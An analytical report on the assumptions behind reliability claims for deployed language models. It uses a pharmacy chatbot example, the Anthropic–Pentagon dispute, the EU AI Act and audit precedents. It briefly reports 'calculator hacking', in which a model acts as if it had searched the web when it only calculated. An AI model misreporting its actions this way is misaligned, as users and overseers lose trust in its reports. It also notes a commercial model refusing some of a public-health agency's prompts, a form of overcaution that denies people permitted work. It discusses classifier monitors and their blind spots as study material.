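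Even so, the idea suggests a better fifth assumption for the pharmacy, that at most 1.1 per cent of conversations are about doses. This is checkable for past traffic, with error rates that anyone can calculate, but it treats all dosing questions as equally risky. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small older model, by up to 76 percentage points. If parents start phrasing their questions in ways the provider never tested, the failure rate on dosing questions could rise even while their share of conversations stays at 1 per cent.

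### What providers learn from usage analysis

Model companies already analyse what people ask, usually through systems that hide individual conversations from their staff. Anthropic introduced one of the first in *Clio* (2024). According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a model first writes a short summary of each user's request, leaving out personal details. Software then clusters similar summaries and discards clusters with few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations. Finally, a model grades the description of each remaining cluster for any personal information it still contains.

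Discarding small clusters protects privacy, but it also hides rare kinds of questions, which may be the dangerous ones. Suppose the pharmacy has 100,000 conversations a month, and 40 of them concern a medicine that parents have to dilute. That cluster is too small to appear in the results. If the model gets the dilution wrong in 4 of the 40, this medicine alone accounts for 4 dangerous answers per 100,000 conversations, four times the promised limit. The provider could lower the threshold, but smaller clusters would reveal more about the people in them. *Clio* already acknowledges that personal information might survive all the safeguards, and *CLIOPATRA* presents an attack designed to extract it.

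Usage analysis works well for common topics. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use of its chat products rose from about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends, when people asked more medical questions. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

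Such regularities help a provider only if its sample covers them. Anthropic's March 2026 report drew on a single week in February, which could not have shown the April peak, and the company has since started sampling every day. The same problem could arise with the pharmacy. Suppose dosing questions make up 1 per cent of conversations on weekdays and 1.5 per cent at weekends, with the same number of conversations each day. A provider that samples only on weekdays will calculate 9 dangerous answers per million, while the true rate over the week is slightly above 10.

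The differences are bigger over longer periods and between countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that writing briefly exceeded 40 per cent of conversations in Brazil in the early period, then fell sharply. By 2025, practical guidance and information seeking had become the most common uses in the countries it covers. Health and wellness was the largest topic cluster in both India (8.0 per cent of conversations) and Brazil (9.2 per cent). A pharmacy chain that opened its website to a second country would have little reason to expect the same mix of requests there.

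### Forecasting failures from old conversations

OpenAI has tested how well past traffic predicts future failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next answer. They graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how often each would occur, then compared the forecasts with the rates in real use after the release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

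Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had looked something up. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the test set-up and the live service. With a perfect test set-up, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so changes in what users asked from one model to the next caused comparatively little error.

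An error of a factor of 2.5 would still be too large for the pharmacy. To stay under 10 per million despite an error of that size, the provider would need a forecast of 4 per million or less. The study also leaves out API and business traffic, which would include the pharmacy's questions. Overall, deployment simulation did about as well as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It had a clearer advantage for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, where its forecasts were closer in 8 of 11 cases.

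Even quite old conversations are of some use in forecasting how a model will behave, but they help little with uses that didn't exist when people wrote them. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. For three recent GPT-5 models, the forecasts were within a factor of about 3 on average. They were much worse for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, which hardly occur in WildChat.

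### Detecting a shift

The easiest shift to detect is a large change in something the provider already counts. Suppose the provider checks 500 conversations and raises an alarm when more than 10 are about doses. If the true share is 1 per cent, it will raise a false alarm just over 1 per cent of the time. It will miss a rise to 5 per cent less than once in 1,000 times. A rise from 1 to 1.2 per cent would also break the promise, but detecting it takes about 29,000 conversations if the rates of false alarms and misses are each 5 per cent. These figures assume that the provider can recognise a dosing question. A classifier that wrongly labelled 1 per cent of routine questions as dosing questions would nearly double the apparent share, so the provider would have to measure that error and correct for it.

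Detectors that make general comparisons between texts don't require anyone to choose a topic in advance. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) tested several on WildChat, comparing two sets of 1,000 prompts each time. MAUVE scores near 1 when two collections are alike and near 0 when they differ. Random samples from the same pool scored 0.96 on average, while prompts from different periods scored 0.54. Perplexity, which reflects how poorly a language model predicts a text, changed much less between random samples and prompts from different periods.

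Seegmiller and Preum found that the size of a shift between training and test prompts didn't show how much harm it did. They trained small models on one set of prompts and had GPT-4o judge them against models trained on prompts like those in the test.

| What differed | Average MAUVE score | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
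| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

MAUVE rated the user groups as more alike than the time periods, yet the change of user group cost the models far more. An alarm based on MAUVE could therefore go off for a harmless change and stay silent for a harmful one. (The paper's headline figure of a 73 per cent "loss" is the average share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy.)

A detector that monitors only the questions can't detect a change in the right answers. If a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a painkiller, customers will keep asking the same question and the model may keep giving the old answer. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of systems that answer only when their confidence is high enough, examined shifts of this type. With 2,000 probes, monitoring detected only 11.3 per cent of a shift of 2.5 per cent. Changes in the mix of requests were easier to repair. When 30 per cent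 of requests were outside the system's scope, the precision of its answers fell to 75.3 per cent. Adjusting exactly for the new mix raised precision to 93.5 per cent, but the system then covered only 45.5 per cent of requests.

### Limiting what the model answers

The provider can control which questions reach the model rather than wait for the mix to change. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 per cent of dosing questions and passes them to a pharmacist. If dosing questions rise to 5 per cent of the traffic, only a tenth of them reach the model, and the overall rate is about 5 per million instead of 41. The promise now holds until dosing questions reach 11 per cent of the traffic, so the provider needs to assume much less about what customers will ask.

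The filter helps less if the questions it misses are unusually hard. A question full of spelling mistakes or slang might confuse both the classifier and the model. Suppose 5 per cent of questions were about dosing, and the model gave dangerous advice in 1 of every 100 conversations that the classifier missed. The overall rate would then be about 51 per million, worse than the 41 per million that the provider calculated without a filter. The provider therefore has to test the model on the questions that the filter misses, not on typical ones.

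A provider could also drop the assumption about the mix. If the model gave dangerous advice in at most 1 in 100,000 conversations of each kind, no mix of them could exceed that rate. For dosing questions, the failure rate would have to fall by a factor of 80, and the provider would need about 300,000 failure-free test conversations about doses alone. The provider would also have to be sure that its list of kinds covered everything customers might ask.

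### The objection that every reliability claim assumes a usage profile

Software engineers might find it unfair to fault language models because their future inputs are unknown. Every estimate of a system's reliability in use depends on the mix of demands placed on it, since a program with many faults can be very reliable if its users seldom trigger them. Engineers call this mix the operational profile, an idea that *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) credits to Musa and colleagues. They have never known the profile exactly, and *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) describes determining it before the software is on the market as difficult, if not impossible. If unknown future inputs ruled out a safety claim, they would also rule out claims about car brakes and power stations.

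Needing such an assumption is normal, as the objection says, but engineers have more evidence for it in a power station than in a foundation model. They can justify the demands they assume for the station's safety system from the design of the plant and the job it does. A text box accepts any question in any language, and Zhao adds that a model's profile has to cover users' expertise, the history of the conversation and the documents the model retrieves. Hostile users add a further difficulty, because someone who finds a question that defeats the safeguards can ask it repeatedly, however rare it was before. Zhao therefore treats reliability claims as a complement to safety and security arguments rather than a replacement for them.

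Zhao keeps the traditional meaning of reliability but proposes narrower claims. In his example, the claim for a model that handles billing disputes specifies the customers, the version of the service, what counts as a serious failure and how long the claim lasts. It requires 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.5 per cent of conversations fail seriously. About 120 failure-free conversations would be enough to show that, so a company could repeat the test whenever its customers or its service changed. The pharmacy's limit is 2,500 times stricter, so Zhao's other suggestion, light monitoring between full tests, would suit the pharmacy better. The provider could count dosing questions every week and grade another 300,000 conversations only when the count or the configuration had changed.

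## Assumptions about what the deployer intends

The pharmacy's sixth assumption is that the chain uses the model's answers to inform customers and that nobody prescribes from them. Counting dosing questions won't show whether this holds, because a customer and a doctor can ask the same question about the same dose and use the answer differently.

The chain's declared purpose, its actual use of the model and its intention can differ. The declared purpose is what the chain has told the provider it will use the model for, for example in their contract. The actual use is what people do with the answers. The intention is what the chain's managers are trying to achieve, including anything they plan to do later. If a doctor at one branch disobeys orders and prescribes based on an answer, the use departs from the declared purpose but the managers' intention doesn't. If the managers plan to let doctors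 prescribe this way from next spring, only the intention differs from the declared purpose until then.

Anyone with a copy of the contract can read the declared purpose. An inspector at a branch can learn how the model is used by comparing prescriptions with its answers. Evidence of what the deployer intends is mostly in emails, meeting minutes and people's heads. A court can order a company to hand over its emails, but a provider usually can't.

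### Two deployers who send the same requests

If two chains send the same requests and only one of them lets doctors prescribe, a provider that examines the requests can do no better than a coin toss at telling them apart. The model's answers don't help, because the model produces them from the requests. Bayes' rule expresses the same point in terms of belief. Let H be the hypothesis that the chain lets doctors prescribe, and let R be everything it has sent:

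P(H | R) / P(not H | R) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(R | H) / P(R | not H)]

If both kinds of chain are equally likely to send R, the last fraction is 1, so a provider whose suspicion starts at 10 per cent will still be at 10 per cent after reading a million requests.

The weak point of this argument is the premise that both chains send the same requests. Honest businesses with different aims usually send different requests, but a deployer with something to hide can try to make its requests match an innocent deployer's by removing patients' names, dividing a task into ordinary-looking parts and doing the revealing steps in its own software. It still needs useful answers, though, and some uses require questions that hardly any innocent deployer would ask. The argument is therefore strongest when the forbidden use needs only everyday help, such as a dose calculation, a translation or a summary.

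The same problem can also make a provider block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to allow use suited to the agency's mission and expertise. The prompts alone couldn't have established that mission or expertise.

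### Traces over many requests

One objection is that a deployer's aims show up in its users' conversations. A single question about a dose reveals little, but doctors write differently from customers and mention kidney function and other prescriptions. Suppose questions like a doctor's make up 0.1 per cent of conversations at a chain that only informs customers and 0.5 per cent at one where doctors prescribe. In 10,000 conversations from each, the provider would expect about 10 such questions from the first chain and 50 from the second. If it flags any chain with more than 25, it will be wrong about either one less than once in 10,000 times.

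The objection is right about some uses. But the provider has detected only that people with medical training are asking questions. These people may be prescribing, or they may be pharmacists double-checking a prescription that a doctor wrote without the model, a use the contract allows. Somebody has to look at what happens in the branch to tell which. The provider can also learn little from the traces about plans that nobody has acted on yet.

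Microsoft's experience in 2025 supports both sides. In May, after criticism of its work for the Israeli military, the company said it had found no evidence that its cloud and AI services had been used to harm people in Gaza, but that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. In August, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud, although Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

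On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said that, because of its privacy commitments, Microsoft had examined its own business records rather than the customer's content. The records supported parts of The Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access.

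The traces were real, and Microsoft acted on them. But a storage bill shows only how much data a customer keeps, and an archive of hospital scans could take up as much space as recorded phone calls. Microsoft knew what to look for because people with inside knowledge had spoken to reporters.

### The dispute over military use

The largest public argument about a deployer's purpose began with four contracts for military AI prototypes. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed them with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Each was worth up to $200 million, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

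Anthropic already supplied Claude Gov, a special version of its model, under a usage policy less restrictive than its commercial one. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without a human decision. The California court called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically and couldn't see the Department's prompts. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the software that produced them couldn't block anything.

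In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to replace the restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. This is the kind of deployment assumption the pharmacy's provider makes, in which the supplier excludes a use because it has no evidence that the model is safe for it. On surveillance, Anthropic argued mainly that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. It also thought Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

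The Department held that the law sets the limits and a supplier shouldn't add its own. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto. His under secretary, Emil Michael, claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. By his account, Anthropic had said in December that the Department would have to call it in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

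Each side had a reasonable worry that didn't depend on the other acting in bad faith. An army can't plan around a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. Anthropic would have been vouching for a model in a use it thought the model was unfit for.

Hegseth set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. That afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department the same day.

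### What OpenAI could verify

OpenAI published parts of that agreement on 28 February and amended it on 2 March. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It states that running the models only in the cloud will let the company "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". Whether the company can do this depends on the condition. The table assumes that OpenAI's safeguards can read all the traffic. OpenAI's description suggests this but doesn't state it for classified work.

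| Condition | Kind of assumption | What OpenAI could observe | What it would still need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models run only in the cloud, never on edge devices (computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone) | Configuration | Where it has installed the models | Whether anyone has copied the weights |
| OpenAI runs the "safety stack", including classifiers | Configuration | Which safeguards ran on each request | How often they miss a forbidden use |
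| Security-cleared OpenAI staff are "in the loop" | Work by people | Where its staff are and what they report | What the Department doesn't show them |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA don't use the service | User population | Which organisations have accounts | Whether another office passes on the answers |
| Nobody intentionally uses the system for domestic surveillance | Intention | Prompts, supplied data and answers | Who the people in the data are, where the data came from and what the user meant to do |
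| The system doesn't direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Actual use | Requests about targets | Whether a person made the decision |
| The system doesn't take over high-stakes decisions that need human approval | Actual use | The model's recommendation | Whether an official considered it or just clicked "approve" |

OpenAI can check the cloud-only condition well, because it supplies the models and knows where they run. It also concludes from this condition that the models can't power fully autonomous weapons, because those would need edge deployment. That conclusion holds for a drone that has to run its model onboard after losing its radio link. It is less convincing for a system that stays connected, since software could use a cloud model to choose among targets and then send the choice to a weapon.

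The surveillance condition is the hardest to check. Two offices might each upload phone locations and purchase records for 500 people, identified only by numbers, and ask the model who has been meeting whom. One list contains suspected foreign agents abroad and the other contains residents of Ohio. If place names were also coded, the two requests could be identical, and a classifier would have to allow both or block both. The file that links the numbers to names is on the Department's systems. A careless office might write "US citizens" in the prompt, and OpenAI's classifiers could catch that breach, but they still couldn't verify that there are no others.

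The amendment of 2 March made clear that the prohibition also covers surveillance using personal data bought commercially. But it also made the condition harder to check, because it forbids the Department to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance and explains this as a ban on "deliberate" tracking. If OpenAI found that an office had analysed the messages of 40 Americans, the Department could reply that the messages had turned up by accident in a foreign investigation, so even a complete record of what the office did might not settle whether it broke the contract.

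The meaning of the conditions may also change. OpenAI says later changes to the surveillance and weapons laws won't loosen the limits, because the contract refers to those laws "as they exist today". But the published wording ties only the Department's autonomous weapons directive to a dated version. The surveillance clause refers to laws by name and to "applicable" directives.

Outsiders can't even be sure of the contract's full text. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 contract that calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft, and that it rejected the phrase and the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document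 was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The dispute matters for the second row of the table because a model trained to refuse less would be a different configuration, even with every classifier switched on.

OpenAI contrasts its approach with that of companies that relied mainly on usage policies, and the court's description of Claude Gov supports this contrast. Anthropic had clear prohibitions but no way of seeing whether the Department kept to them, while OpenAI has a better view of the traffic but accepted looser terms. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* points out that OpenAI's contract would allow surveillance or weapons uses that fall within existing law and Pentagon policy, whereas Anthropic wanted to ban them regardless. Amodei was harsher, calling the agreed safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.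 He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, but the table partly supports his criticism where conditions depend on use or intention.

### Critics, courts and the position in November 2026

Hegseth had made the supply chain designation under two laws, and two courts have since reached opposite results. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the designation under one law was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

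Intention was central to the difference. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court disputed neither that the first law requires a bad motive nor that Anthropic had none. The majority read the second law as not requiring a motive, but the dissenting judge thought it did. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

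The Department couldn't verify Anthropic's intentions, just as Anthropic couldn't verify the Department's. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The California court had noted that the Department and its cloud suppliers test every new Claude model before approving it, which at least checks what the model does.

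Outside critics have attacked the designation more than the contract terms. Seventeen former national security officials, including former intelligence director Avril Haines, asked the appeals court in October to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their argument that no company can keep a commitment to safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to such a designation. If they are right, a provider that suspected a breach would hesitate to raise it. More than 600 Google employees had urged the company not to accept classified work. Google's contract reportedly gives it no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

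The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). For now, the Department can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in their work for the Department. Other federal agencies can still use it under the September ruling. OpenAI restated its three red lines in July and now supports legislation on the riskiest military uses (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

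### What a warranty is worth

When a provider can't check a purpose, it usually asks the deployer to sign a declaration or a warranty. A declaration states what the deployer will use the model for. A warranty is a contractual promise that a statement is true, and it gives the other party a legal claim if the statement is false. If the pharmacy chain warrants that nobody prescribes from the model's answers and a doctor does so, the provider can end the contract and perhaps recover its losses. It may also have a better defence if an injured patient sues. In the terms of assume-guarantee contracts, the warranty makes the chain responsible for keeping the deployment within the assumptions but doesn't ensure that the chain does so.

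A signature is weak evidence because nearly everyone signs. Suppose 10 per cent of chains intend to let doctors prescribe. If every honest chain signs and so do 95 per cent of the others, about 9.5 per cent of signatories have that intention, so the provider has learned almost nothing. If the threat of damages deterred half of the dishonest chains from signing, the share would fall to about 5 per cent.

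The threat of damages deters a chain only if the chance of discovery is high enough. Suppose a chain would save $200,000 by prescribing from the answers, and the damages for breach are $1 million. With a 2 per cent chance of discovery, the expected damages are $20,000, so a chain that cares only about money will sign the promise and break it. The expected damages exceed the savings only when the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent. For this reason, suppliers in some industries back up declarations of end use with inspections.

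OpenAI says it could terminate the contract, as with any other, if the government broke the agreement. Termination would stop further use through OpenAI's cloud, but OpenAI would first have to find out about the breach, and termination couldn't undo surveillance that had already taken place.

A provider can sometimes improve the promise by removing intention from it. "The chain doesn't intend to prescribe" gives an auditor very little to examine, so the provider could replace it with "No prescription at any branch cites or copies an answer from the model," which the auditor can test against a sample of prescriptions. The new wording also covers the disobedient doctor, whose patients face the same risk whatever the managers intended.

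### Intended purpose in EU law

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines the "intended purpose" of an AI system as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so the purpose can be found in documents without investigating anyone's private aims. The Act's roles differ slightly from those used so far. A pharmacy chain that builds an assistant on someone else's model and offers it under its own name would normally be the provider of that AI system, while the company that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model.

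Article 53 requires the model's provider to give documentation to businesses that want to build the model into their systems. Under Annex XII, this documentation must include the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it can go into and the acceptable use policy. A condition such as "not for prescribing" therefore belongs in the documentation, but neither provision requires the provider to find out whether customers comply with it.

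The Act classes deciding which emergency patients to treat first as a high-risk use. If a hospital repurposed the chain's assistant for this, Article 25 would make the hospital the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that go with it. The original provider would normally have to cooperate and hand over technical information. But if it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, it would not have to hand over the documentation, even if the hospital had ignored that restriction.

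The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines apply similar reasoning to whole models. If a company clearly and unequivocally excludes its model from the EU market, but another business builds it into a product and sells that product there, that business counts as the model's provider. Again, the written exclusion determines who is responsible, and someone else has to discover the breach.

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of the intended purpose. A company that sold a high-risk medical assistant and expected doctors to go beyond the instructions would have to plan for that, even if every customer had signed a promise not to. These rules would not have applied to the American dispute had it arisen in Europe, because Article 2 exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or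 national security purposes.

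## Compliance audits of downstream businesses as a precedent

A provider can test whether prescriptions copy the model's answers only if somebody visits the branches to look at prescriptions. Governments and companies in other fields have long tried to find out what happens to the products and data they hand over to businesses, and some of the results are public.

### What an inspector can reach

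An inspector at the pharmacy chain could examine evidence that never passes through the provider's API. The chain's log may show that its pharmacists reviewed every flagged answer. But if two pharmacists reviewed 5,000 answers between them, working 20 hours each, they spent an average of about 29 seconds on each answer. The inspector can calculate this from the timestamps and the staff rota. The inspector can also add wrong answers to the queue and count how many the pharmacists catch.

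If the chain runs its own filter, the inspector can feed it dangerous answers and see which get through. Comparing the model's answers with what customers saw on the website would show whether the chain's software cuts off warnings. Asking ten pharmacists what they would do if they saw an adult dose for a toddler would probably reveal more than training records, which show only who attended a course. The chain's accounts may include an invoice from another model company, which could reveal night-time traffic that the provider never receives.

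Inspectors announce most visits in advance, so the chain could put extra pharmacists on duty that day. Records from earlier weeks are harder to improve for the visit.

### Five precedents

| Precedent | Who checks whom | How | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's app developers, under a 2019 order | Facebook checks developers, and an independent assessor checks Facebook | Developers certify that they comply, and the assessor runs its own tests | Yearly for certificates, every two years for the assessor |
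| PCI DSS, the card-payment security standard | Approved assessors check larger businesses, and many smaller ones assess themselves | Assessors examine systems, documents and a sample of sites | Yearly, often with an interim assessment |
| US end-use checks on exports | Government officers check foreign buyers | Officers visit the premises | Only if officials select the shipment |
| New York City's law on hiring algorithms | An independent auditor checks the tool, and the city checks the employer | The auditor compares selection rates by sex and race, and the employer publishes the result | Yearly for the audit, mainly after complaints for the city |
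| SOC 2 reports on service companies | An accounting firm checks the service company but not its customers | The firm tests the company's controls | Usually yearly |

### Signed promises and untested conditions

Facebook's position was much like a model provider's, because outside businesses built apps on its platform. In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, released a personality quiz that collected data about its users and their Facebook friends. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. When Facebook heard about this from journalists in 2015, it banned the app and demanded that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica certify that they had deleted the data, which both did. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica still had some of it.

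The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had already brought one case against Facebook. *US v Facebook Opinion Approving Deal* recounts that the FTC accused Facebook of misleading users about, among other things, the steps it took to verify developers' security and privacy practices. Facebook settled in 2012 and, according to the Justice Department, agreed to run a privacy programme that addressed the risks of giving developers access to user data. In a new complaint in 2019, the Justice Department alleged that Facebook had let some developers keep collecting data about users' friends, in some cases until June 2018.

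Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty and accepted a stricter order. The order requires Facebook to cut off developers who don't certify that they follow its policies or can't justify their need for particular data, according to Help Net Security's *FTC wants Facebook to boost accountability and transparency, imposes $5 billion penalty*. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its compliance officers must certify the company's own compliance to the FTC every quarter, and they face civil and criminal penalties if a certificate is false.

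Cambridge Analytica had also signed a certificate, so requiring more certificates from developers doesn't obviously fix what went wrong. The bigger change is probably that Facebook's executives are now personally accountable for the privacy programme, which gives them a reason to look at what developers do. The assessor must gather its own evidence about Facebook instead of relying mainly on what managers say, but developers, who are one step further from the regulator, can still meet the certification requirement by signing a form.

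In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on the controls of a company that provides a service to other businesses, following a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report can also list untested conditions called "complementary user entity controls", which are the controls that the company assumed its customers would have when it designed its own. For instance, a payroll service might assume that customers report when an employee leaves so that the service can close the employee's login.

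The auditor concludes that the company's controls met their objectives, provided that the customers' controls also worked, and states that it didn't test the customers' controls. This is an assume-guarantee contract in accounting terms, and the reports don't include a failure rate for the customers' controls. A model provider could commission a similar report on its filter and list the pharmacist's review as a customer control, and the report would be accurate even if no pharmacist had ever reviewed an answer.

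### What repeated assessments find

Businesses that accept payment cards have to meet PCI DSS, a standard of 12 requirements, each with many detailed controls. The PCI Security Standards Council writes it, and the card companies and banks enforce it. Verizon, which carries out assessments, has published figures on how many organisations met every requirement at an interim assessment, held between the annual ones.

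| Edition of Verizon's report | Fully compliant at the interim assessment |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 11.1% |
| 2015 | 20% |
| 2017 | 55.4% |
| 2018 | 52.5% |
| 2020 | 27.9% |

The first two figures follow from failure rates given by Digital Transactions, and the 2017 figure comes from Verizon. The other two come from the PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* and Security Management's *Payment Problems*.

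These rates are less alarming than they look because full compliance is a very strict measure. If a standard had 250 controls, and each independently had a 99.5 per cent chance of still being in place, only 29 per cent of organisations would pass. A business that fails may have let one password rule lapse, or it may have no security at all. The organisations also aren't a random sample, since they all use professional assessors.

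Digital Transactions quotes Verizon's warning that passing an assessment proves only that the company could demonstrate compliance "at that moment", for the selected sites, devices and systems. Similarly, an auditor who visits 5 of the pharmacy chain's 400 branches can't be sure that the other 395 comply, particularly if the chain chooses the 5.

Verizon reported in 2017 that none of the organisations whose card breaches it had investigated was fully compliant at the time of the breach, which is evidence in favour of the standard. But nearly half of the organisations in that year's ordinary assessments weren't compliant either. An investigator who knows there was a breach also has a good idea of where to look for the failed control, so the comparison makes compliance look more protective than it is.

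### Visits to foreign buyers

The United States restricts exports of goods with military uses and checks how some buyers use them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles goods that also have civilian uses. Its specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence for suspicious transactions. Officers, most of them stationed at embassies, then visit the buyer to confirm that the goods are there and being used as intended.

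Each check ends in one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer complies, "unfavourable" means there are signs of a breach, and "unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, for example because nobody could find the company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, 1,786 of them after shipment.

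The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covers 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. Officials rated 38 of them unfavourable and 94 unverified, together about 20 per cent. The checks did find problems, and the bureau takes this as proof that they work. But the bureau chose these shipments because they looked suspicious, so the figure doesn't show how common problems are among the shipments it never checked.

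The State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks defence exports. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, 27 per cent of the more than 350 cases closed in the 2025 fiscal year were unfavourable, down from over a third the year before. The most common cause was refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. Blue Lantern therefore seems to count as unfavourable many cases that the Commerce Department would call unverified, so its 27 per cent is more comparable to the Commerce programme's 20 per cent than to the 6 per cent that Commerce rated unfavourable. Officials responded by refusing licences, removing companies from pending applications, adding names to a watch list or referring cases for enforcement.

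The checks cover a tiny share of exports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 checks and 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong over five years, or about one check per 14,600 exports. The bureau objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit, saying that most exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many, such as farm goods, pose no such risk. That objection is fair, but it doesn't show how many risky shipments went unchecked.

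Auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open, including 23 that officers had never carried out. Managers didn't know this until the auditors told them, partly because their software couldn't send reminders. In the Russia audit, 7 of the 38 unfavourable results had produced no investigative lead. Staff had left 15 of the 94 unverified parties off the watch list, and had added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. A safety case that cites an audit programme should therefore give the number of audits planned, the number completed and what happened after each failure.

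### A law whose scope depends on use

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring algorithms to commission a yearly bias audit, publish it and notify applicants about the algorithm. *Null Compliance* (2024) is the best-known attempt to measure whether employers comply. Its 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, and found audits from 18 (about 5 per cent) and notices from 13 (about 3 per cent).

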